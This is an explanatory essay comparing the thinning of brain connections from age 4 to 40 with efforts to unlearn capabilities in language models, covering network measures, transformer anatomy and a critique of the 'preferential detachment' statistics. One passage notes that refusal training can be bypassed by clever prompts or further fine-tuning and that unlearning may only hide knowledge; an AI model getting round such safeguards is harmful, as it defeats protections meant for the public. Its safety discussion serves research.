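# Brain development's pruning pattern as a model for removing capabilities from trained networks

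## What hubs, modules, pruning and unlearning are

The wiring of the human brain keeps changing from childhood well into adulthood. In *Preferential Detachment During Human Brain Development* (2013), Lim, Han and colleagues used diffusion scans, which track the movement of water along nerve fibres. Their results suggest that the maturing brain loses many fibres but keeps its overall organisation. Engineers have a seemingly related problem when they want to remove one ability from a trained artificial neural network, such as knowledge of how to build a weapon, and leave everything else working. The question is whether the brain's pattern of loss could show them what to cut.

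The question borrows words from network science and from machine learning, and several of them ("weight", "pruning", "redundant") change meaning between the two fields.

### Nodes, connections and hubs

A network is a set of nodes joined by connections, or edges. In the scan studies, each node is a brain region, and each connection is the whole bundle of streamlines joining two regions. A streamline is a path that software traces through the scan, a rough proxy for nerve fibres. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Developmental Connectomics of the Human Brain*, distinguish binary networks, where a connection is either present or absent, from weighted networks, where each connection also has a strength. A connection that loses half its streamlines has thinned but is still present, so the change appears in a weighted network but not in a binary one.

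A hub is a node with unusual importance to the rest of the network. Stam (2024), in *Hub overload and failure as a final common pathway*, compares hubs to major airports, which handle a large part of all air traffic. The simplest measure of importance is degree, the number of connections a node has. Another is betweenness, the share of all shortest paths that run through the node. A node with only two connections has low degree but high betweenness if it is the sole link between two halves of the network. Some hubs connect mostly to nodes in their own neighbourhood, while others link distant neighbourhoods. Stam describes a simulation based on scans of 56 healthy people, in which an attack aimed at the hubs disrupted the whole network far more than a random attack did.

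A connection also has a betweenness, called edge betweenness, which is the number of shortest paths between pairs of nodes that run through it. Edge betweenness doesn't measure how thick the connection is.

### Modules and modularity

A module is a group of nodes more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network. That is loose, and Fortunato and Castellano (2007), in *Community Structure in Graphs*, stress that no single precise definition exists. In practice most researchers divide the network into candidate modules and then score the division with a quantity called modularity:

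Q = Σ [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the modules, each labelled c. The network has m connections, L_c is the number with both ends inside module c, and d_c is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in c. So L_c/m is the fraction of all connections that fall inside the module. The squared term is approximately the fraction expected there if the network were rewired at random while every node kept its degree. The m connections have 2m ends, and d_c of them belong to module c, so the probability that both ends of a randomly rewired connection land in c is about (d_c/2m)².

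Two triangles joined by a single connection form a network of six nodes and seven connections. Each triangle has three internal connections, and its nodes' degrees add up to seven (2 + 2 + 3). If each triangle is treated as a module, it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one module gives a Q of zero. Q is always below one, and it is negative for a bad division.

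Fortunato and Castellano warn that Q tends to be higher for larger networks with the same kind of structure, so scores from networks of different sizes are not comparable. They also warn that random networks, which should have no modules, can still reach fairly high values. A study that divides every brain into the same regions largely avoids the size problem, but a high Q alone is still weak evidence of modules.

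### Efficiency and small worlds

Modularity describes how a network divides. Global efficiency describes how easily it communicates as a whole. Latora and Marchiori, in *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks*, defined it as the average of one over the distance, taken across all pairs of nodes:

E = [1/(N(N − 1))] Σ 1/d_ij

Here N is the number of nodes, d_ij is the length of the shortest path from node i to node j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different nodes. In the simplest case, length means the number of connections on the path. If no path exists from i to j, d_ij is infinite and the pair contributes zero.

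In the two-triangle network, seven pairs of nodes are one step apart, four are two steps apart and four are three steps apart. Efficiency, the average of the inverse distances, is therefore (7 + 4/2 + 4/3)/15, or about 0.69. Cutting the bridge reduces the contribution of the nine pairs it connected to zero, so efficiency falls to 0.40. Modularity rises from 0.36 to 0.50 because no edge joins the two triangles anymore. Researchers report both measures because a network can look more modular when it has simply broken in two.

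Both formulas extend to weighted networks. Q uses sums of connection strengths instead of counts, and researchers usually treat stronger connections as shorter when they calculate efficiency.

A small-world network combines dense local clustering with short paths between distant nodes. Latora and Marchiori started with a ring of 1,000 nodes, each connected to its 20 nearest neighbours, which gave excellent local links but poor long-range ones. They then rewired connections at random, creating shortcuts across the ring. With roughly a tenth of the connections rewired, global efficiency had almost reached 0.4, the level of a fully random network, with little loss of local connectivity.

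They also measured local efficiency, which applies the same formula to each node's immediate neighbours with the node itself removed. This measures how well the neighbours would still communicate if that node failed. A map of 69 areas of the macaque cortex scored 0.52 globally and 0.70 locally, so when one area fails, its neighbours still have other routes between them. The Boston subway, with distances measured geographically, scored 0.63 globally and 0.03 locally. It moves people across the city efficiently, but closing one station leaves its neighbours poorly connected to each other.

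According to Cao and colleagues' review, small-world organisation, modules and hubs are in place by birth. Later development adjusts this layout.

### What a language model is made of

The artificial networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve its predictions. Barolo (2026) writes in *From Tokens To Agents* that the model's knowledge is stored in its weights. There is no separate file of facts from which an engineer could delete an entry.

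Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers, a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this running vector as the residual stream. No layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, in two steps:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)
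x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The attention step moves information between tokens using several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head scores every earlier token for relevance, averages their contents weighted by those scores, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Heads can specialise, with some consistently picking out the adjacent word and others linking a verb to its distant subject.

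The feed-forward step works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, W_in, applies a simple non-linear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies again by a second matrix, W_out:

FeedForward(x) = g(x·W_in)·W_out

Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neurons" for the numbers in the middle, just after g. Each neuron has one column of W_in, which determines the pattern in the stream that activates it, and one row of W_out, which determines what it adds to the block's output. That output is the sum of the neurons' contributions, so deleting a neuron removes one term and leaves the block's other terms unchanged, although every later layer then receives a slightly different input.

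According to Barolo, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, and attention holds the other third. Many recent models split the feed-forward layers into smaller sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which run for each token. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 284 billion weights, about 13 billion of them active for each token. The model also has four parallel residual streams instead of the single stream in older designs. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes a mix of shared experts and "routed" experts, which the model selects for each token.

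The word "weight" has two meanings here. In a brain scan, the weight of a connection is a count of streamlines and cannot be negative. In a transformer, a weight is a multiplier that can be positive or negative. Its size determines how strongly it scales a signal, but not how often a signal comes through. A neuron with very large weights may be inactive on almost all text, so finding the "most-used" parts of a model requires running data through it and recording which parts become active.

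### Pruning

In a brain, pruning means eliminating synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) or axons (the fibres that carry signals between them). In an artificial network, it means setting weights to zero, either individually or in whole units such as neurons and attention heads. To prune a feed-forward neuron, an engineer zeroes the weights that lead into and out of it. Ablation is the same kind of operation, but its purpose is to learn what a part contributes by switching it off.

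Engineers normally prune a network to save money on storage, computation and energy, and they usually judge success by how little its performance changes. The selective pruning method in *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) instead deletes neurons to make a model worse at a chosen task while it stays good at others.

### Unlearning, and how it differs from refusal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability or body of knowledge and keeps the rest. In this literature, a capability is defined by performance on a dataset, so two datasets define the task. Performance should fall on the forget set and stay the same on the retain set. To remove programming ability, for instance, an engineer might use computer code as the forget set and general text as the retain set.

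*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups the reasons for unlearning under privacy, copyright and safety. A person may have a legal right to have their data deleted, or a publisher may object to the use of its books. As a safety example, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose knowledge could help someone develop new cyberweapons. An alternative is to keep such material out of the training data. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of modern datasets, and *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that filtering out a topic with both harmful and harmless uses removes the harmless ones too.

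Successful unlearning means different things for privacy and for safety. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the privacy version, in which the forget set is an exact portion of the training data and the unlearned model should be approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without that portion. If a deleted fact also appears elsewhere in the training data, the retrained model may still give it, and a correctly unlearned model should then give it too. That might be enough for data protection, but it doesn't help if the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge about weapons.

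Lee and colleagues define unlearning in terms of capabilities. Their forget and retain sets are samples of unwanted and wanted abilities, and neither needs to come from the training data. Unlearning succeeds if the model does well on the retain set and badly on the forget set, even after strong attempts to restore the lost ability. One such attempt is a relearning test, which briefly retrains the model on the forget set to see how fast the ability returns. Yoon and colleagues would call this goal capability suppression rather than unlearning. But a comparison with brain development needs Lee and colleagues' definition, since nobody proposes that adolescents forget a specific list of experiences.

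Yoon and colleagues are right that the capability definition leaves the boundary of a capability unclear. It doesn't specify whether a model that has lost the ability to help with bombs should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. Whoever builds the forget set simply has to decide. The retain set is harder to specify. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that it should cover every fact unrelated to the target, and nobody can list them all. Any actual retain set is a small sample, and damage outside it can easily go unnoticed.

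All of this takes more work than training a model to refuse, which developers already do routinely by rewarding it for declining certain requests. For ordinary users, the result may look identical to unlearning. But Lee and colleagues observe that such training discourages a model from using a capability on common inputs while leaving the capability intact. A cleverly worded prompt can get around the refusal, as can a little further training by anyone who has a copy of the weights. Yoon and colleagues accept that blocking the answer is often enough, for example where the only risk is that a user reads something they should not. It is not enough where a determined person can modify the model. Unlearning is meant to leave such a person nothing to recover, but *ConceptGuard* calls it "a candidate, not a settled solution" and warns that current methods may only hide the knowledge.

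### Two senses of "redundant"

It is tempting to describe both brain pruning and unlearning as the removal of what is redundant. The word covers two quite different situations.

A part can be redundant because it has a duplicate. Suppose a hundred fibres run between two brain regions and thirty disappear. If the remaining seventy carry the same signals well enough, tests of the brain before and after the loss would show no difference. Ordinary pruning of artificial networks is meant to remove parts like these.

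A capability can also be redundant in the sense that the model's owner does not want it. For example, a public chatbot does not need knowledge of how to culture a pathogen. But the neurons that support this knowledge may have no duplicates, and some may also support knowledge of ordinary biology. The aim here is to remove a function, so the procedure has failed if an observer finds no difference afterward.

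Duplicates even make unlearning harder. Pochinkov and Schoots note that after an engineer prunes one part of a model, a "backup" part often takes over its task. This is one reason they prune in small steps and remeasure every neuron's importance after each step. A backup is useful when compressing a model, but someone removing a capability has to find and delete the backup as well.

Brain development can therefore guide unlearning only if a rule that picks out spare fibres can also pick out the parts of a network that an unwanted ability needs and the wanted abilities don't.

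## What brain scans from age 4 to 40 showed

The brain's small-world and modular layout is in place early, but its tissue keeps changing for decades. Lim and colleagues suspected that these changes mostly affect connections that matter little to the overall layout. They predicted that long connections, thin connections and connections between modules would lose less than the rest. They tested this with scans of 121 people aged 4 to 40 from a public database.

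The study scanned each person only once, so a change "with age" is a difference between younger and older people, rather than a loss of fibres observed in one brain over time.

### How the scans became networks

Software divided each brain into 82 regions. Each hemisphere had 34 on the cortex (the folded outer layer) and seven deeper ones. A tracking program then started one streamline at the centre of every voxel, a cube of tissue two millimetres across, and extended it in the direction in which water moved most easily, limiting turns to 35 degrees. This is deterministic tractography, in which the same starting point always produces the same path. Some later studies used probabilistic tractography, which samples many possible paths.

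With 82 regions there are 3,321 possible pairs, and the average person had connections between about 396 of them, or 12%.

Lim and colleagues sorted each person's connections in three ways. A connection was thick if it had more streamlines than that person's average connection, and thin if it had fewer. They separated long from short connections by the same rule, based on path length. They also separated connections within a module from those between two modules. The three sortings overlap only partly, since just 47% of the connections between modules were also long.

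For each group of connections they then fitted a straight line:

streamlines = β₀ + β₁·age + β₂·sex + error

The slope β₁ is the number of streamlines gained or lost per year of age, after adjusting for sex. The model included a curved age effect, or a separate slope for each sex, only where it clearly improved the fit.

### Where the streamlines were lost

The total number of streamlines fell by about 69 per year of age, and most of the fall came from a few kinds of connection.

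| Connections | Change in streamlines per year of age |
|---|---|
| All | −68.9 |
| Thick | −60.2 |
| Thin | −8.7 |
| Short | −61.5 |
| Within modules | −61.3 |
| Between modules | no significant change (p = 0.07) |

Thick connections account for 87% of the loss. Lim and colleagues describe the slope for thick connections as about eight times steeper than the slope for thin ones, but the slopes they report give a ratio of just under seven.

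The loss of connections between modules was just short of statistical significance. Subtracting the loss within modules from the total loss leaves 7.6 streamlines a year, so connections between modules probably thinned too, but by too little to establish with 121 people. Long connections thinned significantly only in females.

A group with more connections would lose more streamlines even if the loss were random. Lim and colleagues tested for this and found that the number of connections in each group did not explain the pattern. Whether the loss is selective also depends on how many streamlines each group had to begin with. The team repeated the analysis of individual connections with three other tracking settings, which allowed sharper turns, more starting points or both, and got consistent results.

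That analysis covered the 128 connections that all 121 people had in common, about a third of a typical person's total. Half of these changed with age. In both sexes, 55 had fewer streamlines in older people and two had more. Another seven changed in one sex only. The reductions were most pronounced in the frontal lobe. This part of the study reveals little about faint connections, because it excluded any connection that the software missed in even one person.

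The decline also came earlier in females. Among participants aged 4 to 28, the total stayed stable in males but not in females.

### What stayed the same, and what only nearly did

Older people had about as many connections as younger ones (p = 0.45 for a trend in edge density). Lim and colleagues think it more likely that the same connections survived with fewer streamlines than that new connections replaced lost ones. They reason that new connections form mostly early in development, and that thin connections, the ones at risk of vanishing, lost little.

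Modularity showed no significant trend either (p = 0.18), and the assignment of regions to modules did not differ with age. But 20 of the 82 regions changed how they divided their connections between their own module and others. The basal ganglia, deep structures involved in movement and reward, became more connected to other modules. Parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, became more connected to their own module.

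Efficiency fell with age. To measure it, Lim and colleagues compared each brain with 100 randomly rewired versions that kept every region's number of connections and total strength. A score of 1 means the brain is as efficient as the random networks. The brains averaged 0.88 for global efficiency and 4.06 for local efficiency, so they were nearly as efficient as random networks at long-range communication and about four times as efficient locally, which is the small-world pattern. The global score fell by 0.001 per year of age and the local score by 0.019.

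Over the sample's 36-year age range, those slopes add up to about 0.04 and 0.7. A drop of 0.7 from a score near 4 is not negligible. When Lim and colleagues call small-world organisation stable, they mean that brains of every age had it.

### Whether development spares the hubs

Lim and colleagues did not test this. They neither identified hubs nor compared the loss of streamlines at hubs with the loss elsewhere.

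Their sorting of connections by thickness can't replace such a test, since a thin connection may be the only link between two modules. Thickness also doesn't measure use. The scans recorded the movement of water, not signals, so summarising the finding as "loss of the most-used connections" goes beyond the data.

Hagmann, Sporns and colleagues (2010) looked at hubs directly in *White matter maturation reshapes structural connectivity in the late developing human brain*. They scanned 30 people aged 18 months to 18 years and ranked the regions of the cortex by betweenness. Several regions ranked high at every age, including the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex, both near the midline towards the back of the brain. Of the eight regions whose ranks they plotted against age, only one showed a significant trend, and only in the left hemisphere. Roughly half of all shortest paths ran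 through a central core of regions, and that share did not change significantly with age.

This is good evidence that the hubs stay in the same places, though a sample of 30 people may have been too small to reveal a modest shift. It is weaker evidence that hubs keep their fibres. Hagmann and colleagues defined a connection's strength as its density of streamlines divided by how freely water diffuses along it. Diffusion falls as nerve fibres gain myelin, their insulating sheath, so measured strength rises steeply through childhood, and a hub could lose some of its fibres and still keep its rank.

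Vértes and Bullmore (2014), in *Annual Research Review*, write that the hubs appear largely fixed by the age of two, but they cite Hagmann's study for this, so their review is not separate evidence on the point. Cao and colleagues draw on several further studies and reach a similar view of childhood and adolescence. They also report that the "rich club", the dense set of connections among the hubs, is in place in childhood and stays stable. Within that layout, they describe frontal and temporal hubs growing stronger and subcortical hubs growing weaker, which fits what Lim and colleagues saw in the basal ganglia.

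In *Modular Segregation of Structural Brain Networks Supports the Development of Executive Function*, Baum, Ciric and colleagues (2016) came closest to testing hub connections, using a much larger sample of 882 people aged 8 to 22. They defined a hub edge as a connection in the top quarter for edge betweenness, which measures how many of the network's shortest paths run through a connection. The connections that strengthened with age included more hub edges than expected by chance, both within and between modules. Some of this association may come from the method, because shortest paths favour strong connections, so a connection that strengthens tends to have more of them run through it. Even so, the result does not support the idea that the brain weakens its hub connections as it matures.

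### More modular or less?

Baum and colleagues were mainly interested in modules, and here they disagree with Lim and colleagues. Their chief measure was the participation coefficient, which describes how a region spreads its connections across modules:

P = 1 − Σ (k_c/k)²

Here k is the total strength of the region's connections and k_c is the part that goes to module c. A region connected only to its own module scores 0, and one that splits its connections equally between two modules scores 0.5. The average score fell with age because connections within modules grew stronger while those between modules grew weaker. Modularity and global efficiency both rose, which is unusual because separating a network into modules normally makes its paths longer. Baum and colleagues attribute the combination to the strengthening of hub edges.

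The largest study found the opposite trend in modularity. Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, combined nine datasets covering 3,802 people from birth to age 90. They calculated a dozen network measures and found that the overall direction of change turned at about ages 9, 32, 66 and 83. Among the 1,728 people between 9 and 32, modularity fell with age (r = −0.30) and global efficiency rose (r = 0.34). Modularity was lowest at 31. These trends are real but not strong, with age accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people.

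Mousley and colleagues contradict themselves on small-worldness, an index that compares a network's clustering with the length of its paths. In one passage they describe rising small-worldness as a distinctive feature of the years from 9 to 32. But in their table its correlation with age in that period is −0.47, the strongest of any measure, and in another passage they list it among the measures that decrease before 32. The table is the better guide because it agrees with their own curve for the whole lifespan, which turns downward at 11 and upward at 27. *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan* (Ahmad and Yap, 2026) also places the low point in young adulthood. The index stayed above 1 throughout, so the networks were small-world at every age.

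| Study | People | Strength of a connection | Modularity with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagmann and colleagues | 30, aged 1.5–18 | streamline density × inverse diffusivity | no consistent trend |
| Lim and colleagues | 121, aged 4–40 | streamline count | no significant trend |
| Baum and colleagues | 882, aged 8–22 | directionality of water movement; streamline count as a check | rises |
| Mousley and colleagues | 1,728, aged 9–32 | rescaled streamline count, strongest connections only | falls |

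Smaller studies disagree about how modularity changes with age. Dennis and colleagues, whose work Vértes and Bullmore summarise, found that modularity and small-worldness decreased between ages 12 and 30. Baum and colleagues list two studies in which modularity rose and one in which it fell. The one in which it fell, *Graph theoretical analysis of developmental patterns of the white matter network*, still describes a stable set of six modules. These two findings are compatible because the same regions can stay grouped together while the boundaries between groups become a little sharper or more blurred, and Q measures only the sharpness.

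Lim and colleagues' null result is also less certain than the word "stable" suggests. Their test statistic for modularity corresponds to a correlation with age of about −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to +0.06. That interval is just wide enough to include the fall that Mousley and colleagues found, and it also includes a slight rise. A straight line fitted from age 4 to 40 would also understate a fall that ends at 31 and then reverses.

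### How weights and thresholds change the answer

Suppose the connection between two regions has 100 streamlines in a child and 80 in an adult, while its fractional anisotropy, a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly water movement follows a single direction, rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as the fibres mature. The connection has weakened by a fifth if measured by streamline count, but strengthened by a quarter if measured by fractional anisotropy, the main measure that Baum and colleagues used. The product of the two measures is unchanged.

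Koenis and colleagues scanned the same group of children at about age 10 and again at about 13. According to Cao and colleagues, local efficiency increased between the scans when Koenis's team weighted the connections by fractional anisotropy, but decreased when the team weighted them by the number of fibres.

The choice of weight also determines which connections dominate the result. Streamline counts vary enormously between connections, so a few very thick ones can largely determine Q. Fractional anisotropy varies much less, so ordinary connections influence Q more. If the thickest connections thin while typical ones mature, the two versions of Q can move in opposite directions in the same brains.

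Thresholds matter because researchers often discard weak connections before measuring anything. Mousley and colleagues kept only the strongest connections in each brain, enough to link exactly 10% of the possible pairs of regions. Fixing the number makes brains comparable, since a network with more connections tends to be more efficient whatever its layout. But a person whose scan shows connections between 11% of pairs loses one connection in eleven, while a person at 20% loses half. If the discarded connections mostly run between modules, the network will look more modular than it is, as the two triangles did without their bridge.

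This particular bias probably doesn't explain the fall that Mousley and colleagues found. Before they fixed the number of connections, the brain networks were sparsest in the early teens and dense around 30. Fixing the number would therefore have removed the most connections from people of about 30. That should have raised their modularity, but modularity was lowest at that age.

More subtly, rescaling could account for part of the rise in weighted efficiency with age. Mousley and colleagues converted the weights in each brain to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing them all by the largest. If the thickest connection shrinks from 1,000 streamlines to 800, a connection that stays at 100 appears to grow from 0.1 to 0.125. This changes weighted efficiency, which depends on the values themselves, but not Q, which depends only on their proportions.

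Researchers also differ in how they define modules. Baum and colleagues applied an existing map, which groups regions that are active together, to every participant. Mousley and colleagues searched for modules in the structural networks, using a version of Q that multiplies the squared term by 0.6. This lowers the penalty for large modules, so the search tends to produce fewer, larger ones. Some connections that another study would count as running between modules then lie inside one.

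Baum and colleagues tested several of these choices, and none explained the whole disagreement. Modularity still rose when they identified modules separately in each person's network. The separation of modules also still increased when they used raw streamline counts, divided the brain into 463 regions instead of 234, or stopped adjusting for head movement and total network strength. They suspect that earlier studies conflicted because their samples were small. That explanation was reasonable in 2016, but it can't explain why a study with twice as many people of similar age found the opposite. Ahmad and Yap nevertheless present increasing separation in adolescence as the established pattern. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the modules persist and that the direction of any small change in how distinct they are is unresolved.

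### Do streamline counts fall at all?

The loss of streamlines is disputed. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the spatiotemporal continuum of structural connectivity development across the human connectome*, examined 590 people aged 8 to 22. They split the cortex into 12 large systems, traced streamlines with probabilistic tractography, filtered the results to make them more biologically accurate, and divided the number of streamlines in each connection by the volume of the systems it joined. This gave 78 connections, including those within a single system. Seventy changed significantly with age, and none decreased significantly at any age. Connections among sensory and movement areas strengthened early and then levelled off, while those among areas for more complex thought strengthened mainly in late adolescence.

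The two studies differ in almost every technical choice, including what they divide the streamline count by, so either trend could partly reflect the method. Age may also explain part of the difference in results. Xu and colleagues studied people only up to age 22, whereas Lim and colleagues included people up to 40 and found no overall decline in males before 28. Some of the loss Lim and colleagues reported may therefore have occurred in the late twenties and thirties. That would not explain their results for females, whose streamline counts were already lower at younger ages.

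## Why thinning thick connections leaves the network's shape intact

If Lim and colleagues are right that the maturing brain loses streamlines mostly from thick connections, it is not very surprising that its modules survive. Modules survive this kind of loss in almost any network where they are dense and have only a few links between them. A small example shows why, and also casts doubt on two common readings of the finding, that the brain sheds its most-used connections and that it selects thick ones for removal.

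### Trimming and cutting

Take the two triangles joined by a bridge, and give every connection a thickness. Each of the six triangle edges has 20 streamlines and the bridge has 2, which makes 122 in all. Of these, 120 lie inside the triangles, and each triangle has half of all the connection ends. With the triangles as modules,

Q = 120/122 − (1/2)² − (1/2)² = 0.484

Global efficiency is still 0.689 if every connection counts as one step, whatever its thickness.

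| Change | Streamlines removed | Q | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.484 | 0.689 |
| Take 2 from every triangle edge | 12 | 0.482 | 0.689 |
| Delete one triangle edge that touches the bridge | 20 | 0.461 | 0.633 |
| Delete the bridge | 2 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

Trimming all six thick edges removes a tenth of the network's streamlines but barely changes the network's shape. Q dips only because the untouched bridge's share of the total rises from 1.6% to 1.8%. Lim and colleagues describe the same side effect in the brain, where connections between modules make up a larger proportion of what remains as those within modules thin.

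Deleting the bridge removes only two streamlines but does the most damage in the table. It also raises Q, as it did before the connections had thicknesses. Deleting a whole triangle edge removes ten times as many streamlines but does much less damage, because its two ends are still connected through the third corner.

Global efficiency is less reliable for detecting a split network when it takes thickness into account. If a connection's length is one divided by its number of streamlines, trimming the thick edges lowers global efficiency by 9% and deleting the bridge lowers it by 12%. These figures are similar because the short, thick connections dominate the average, even though trimming leaves the network intact and deleting the bridge splits it in two. Among the nine pairs of nodes on opposite sides of the bridge, trimming lowers efficiency by about 1%, while deleting the bridge reduces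 it to zero.

Lim and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the brain. They argue that a thick connection can lose streamlines with little effect on the flow of activity because many remain, whereas if a thin connection lost streamlines, the brain would have to make up for it by strengthening synapses or adding more. This is reasonable, but they didn't measure activity.

### Three meanings of "most used"

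A connection might be called "most used" because it has many fibres, lies on many shortest paths, or carries a lot of activity. Diffusion scans give a rough estimate of the number of fibres, and researchers can calculate the shortest paths from the resulting network, but they have to measure activity separately.

In the example, which connection is "most used" depends on whether use is measured by fibres or by shortest paths. The bridge is the thinnest connection, but it has the highest edge betweenness. It carries 9 of the 15 shortest paths, one for each pair of nodes on opposite sides. A triangle edge that touches the bridge carries 4, and the edge opposite carries 1. These numbers stay the same if thicker connections count as shorter. A rule that removed the most used connection would therefore trim the triangles if use meant fibres, but split the network if it meant shortest paths.

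Nothing in the example determines how often the bridge carries signals. Betweenness also assumes that signals take the shortest route, but signals in a brain don't have to.

The thick connections that lose streamlines therefore need not be the busiest ones. Baum and colleagues found that connections with high betweenness tended to strengthen with age, which is some evidence that they aren't.

### Which connections do most harm when lost

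In *Edge vulnerability in neural and metabolic networks*, Kaiser and Hilgetag deleted connections one at a time to see which mattered most. They used maps of fibre connections in the macaque brain (73 regions, 835 connections) and the cat brain (55 regions, 891 connections). They also tested several networks of chemical reactions and proteins, and the German motorways. Kaiser later co-authored Lim and colleagues' study of brain scans.

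Kaiser and Hilgetag measured damage by the change in the average number of steps between nodes. This average leaves out any pair with no path between them, so removing the bridge in the two-triangle network lowers it from 1.8 steps to 1.0, as if communication had improved. They therefore counted a change in either direction as damage, a correction that global efficiency doesn't need.

They then compared four ways of predicting the damage without deleting anything. The best was edge frequency, a close relative of edge betweenness, which correlated with damage at 0.84 in the macaque and 0.77 in the cat. The product of the degrees of the two regions a connection joins, which identifies links between hubs, barely correlated with damage (0.10 and 0.08). Latora and Marchiori (2005), in *Vulnerability and protection of infrastructure networks*, similarly argue that the critical nodes of an infrastructure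 network are not the most connected ones.

Edge frequency and damage are both calculated from the same shortest paths, but that alone doesn't make one predict the other. In random networks of similar size and density, their correlation was only 0.03. Edge frequency predicted damage better when the network had clusters. When Kaiser and Hilgetag built networks from three dense clusters with six connections between them, those six lay on the most shortest paths and did the most damage when lost. A connection inside a cluster has many short detours around it, while one between clusters may have none.

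The danger is smaller in brains than in the two-triangle example. No single deletion split the cat or macaque network, whereas 30% of the motorway links were the only connection between two parts of the network. Losing one connection between clusters in a brain makes some routes longer but leaves all regions connected.

Kaiser and Hilgetag treated all connections as equally thick, so they couldn't tell whether the vulnerable ones are thin. Razban, Pachter and colleagues (2023) ranked connections by thickness in *Early path dominance as a principle for neurodevelopment*. Using 35,731 scans of people from newborns to older adults, they simulated deleting connections from thinnest to thickest and, in a separate run, from shortest to longest. Throughout each run, they recorded the fraction of regions still in the largest connected cluster.

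In the two-triangle network, the bridge would be deleted first, and this fraction would drop at once from 1 to 0.5. Real brains instead lost regions one at a time and never broke into large pieces, even when each region had only one connection left on average. Some thick connections must therefore also link the modules. Deleting the longest connections first produced a decline more like that of a random network, which breaks up suddenly.

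Razban and colleagues conclude that pruning in adolescence has little effect on whether the brain stays connected, because so many connections help to hold it together. That supports the idea that the brain has spare fibres. But by their measure, a region counts as connected whether it has one route to the others or fifty, so a brain could lose many of its shortcuts and still count as fully connected.

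So a connection's thickness is a poor measure of its importance. A thin connection may be a vital shortcut or one of dozens of dispensable links, and we can't tell which from its streamline count alone.

### Is the loss really preferential?

Lim and colleagues call the pattern "preferential detachment". Whether the loss counts as preferential depends heavily on what we would expect indiscriminate loss to look like.

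Suppose every streamline in the example has the same 10% chance of disappearing. The expected loss is 12 streamlines from the triangle edges and 0.2 from the bridge, so the thick edges account for 98% of the loss. They lose more because they contain more streamlines, not because anything selects them. If every connection shrinks by exactly a tenth, Q doesn't change. An artificial network whose weights all shrank by a tenth would also keep its Q, but its outputs could change.

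To rule out chance, Lim and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones. They based the expected losses on the number of connections of each type, not on the number of streamlines in them. In the example, six of the seven edges are thick, so their expected share of the loss would be 86%. If every streamline count were multiplied by 100 and a tenth of the streamlines were removed evenly, the thick edges would lose 1,200 and the bridge 20, against expected losses of about 1,046 and 174. The test would overwhelmingly reject chance, even though every streamline was equally likely to be removed.

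In her doctoral thesis, *The human structural connectome*, Lim (2015) acknowledges that thick connections contain more streamlines by definition and that random loss would therefore change them more. Her test nevertheless uses the number of connections as its baseline.

Thick connections accounted for 87% of the yearly loss of streamlines. The better baseline for that figure is the share of all streamlines that thick connections hold, which the paper's main text doesn't give. If that share is also about 87%, thick connections lost streamlines in proportion to how many they had, and there is no evidence that pruning preferentially affects them.

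The match needn't be exact, because the slopes are uncertain. Thin connections lost 8.7 streamlines a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4 to 13.9. That range is between 5% and 20% of the total loss, so an even loss would fit the data if thick connections held about 80% to 95% of the streamlines.

A share that high is plausible. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, found that the estimated numbers of axons between non-adjacent areas of the cortex roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few connections are enormous and most are small. If streamline counts have the same shape, the share held by connections above the average is

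share = Φ(σ/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the counts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A σ of 1.5 gives 77%, a σ of 2 gives 84%, and a σ of 2.5 gives 89%. With a σ of 2, about two-thirds of connections lie within a factor of seven of the median. That is a wide spread, but Lim and colleagues plot some connections with more than 100 streamlines, and their totals imply an average of somewhere between 10 and 35. So even thinning could explain the contrast between thick and thin connections, although only the actual share would settle it.

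The fraction of streamlines inside modules equals Q plus the chance term, so we can estimate it roughly from Q. Lim describes four main modules, two in each hemisphere, and a small fifth one. Ignoring the fifth and treating the other four as equal gives a chance term of 0.25. The plotted values of Q run from about 0.50 to 0.64, so roughly 75% to 89% of streamlines are inside modules.

Taking 80% as a round figure, an even loss would remove about 14 streamlines a year from connections between modules. The measured loss was 7.6, so these connections may have thinned at about half the rate of those within modules, which would have protected them. But the confidence interval on the measured loss extends to about 16 a year, so the data don't rule out an even loss here either.

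Two other results do suggest that the loss was uneven, and one is the fall in efficiency. If researchers set a connection's length to one over its streamline count, thinning every connection by the same proportion lowers the efficiency of a brain and of its randomly rewired versions by that proportion too, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Lim and colleagues found that this ratio fell with age, most clearly for local efficiency, so local clusters probably lost more than their share.

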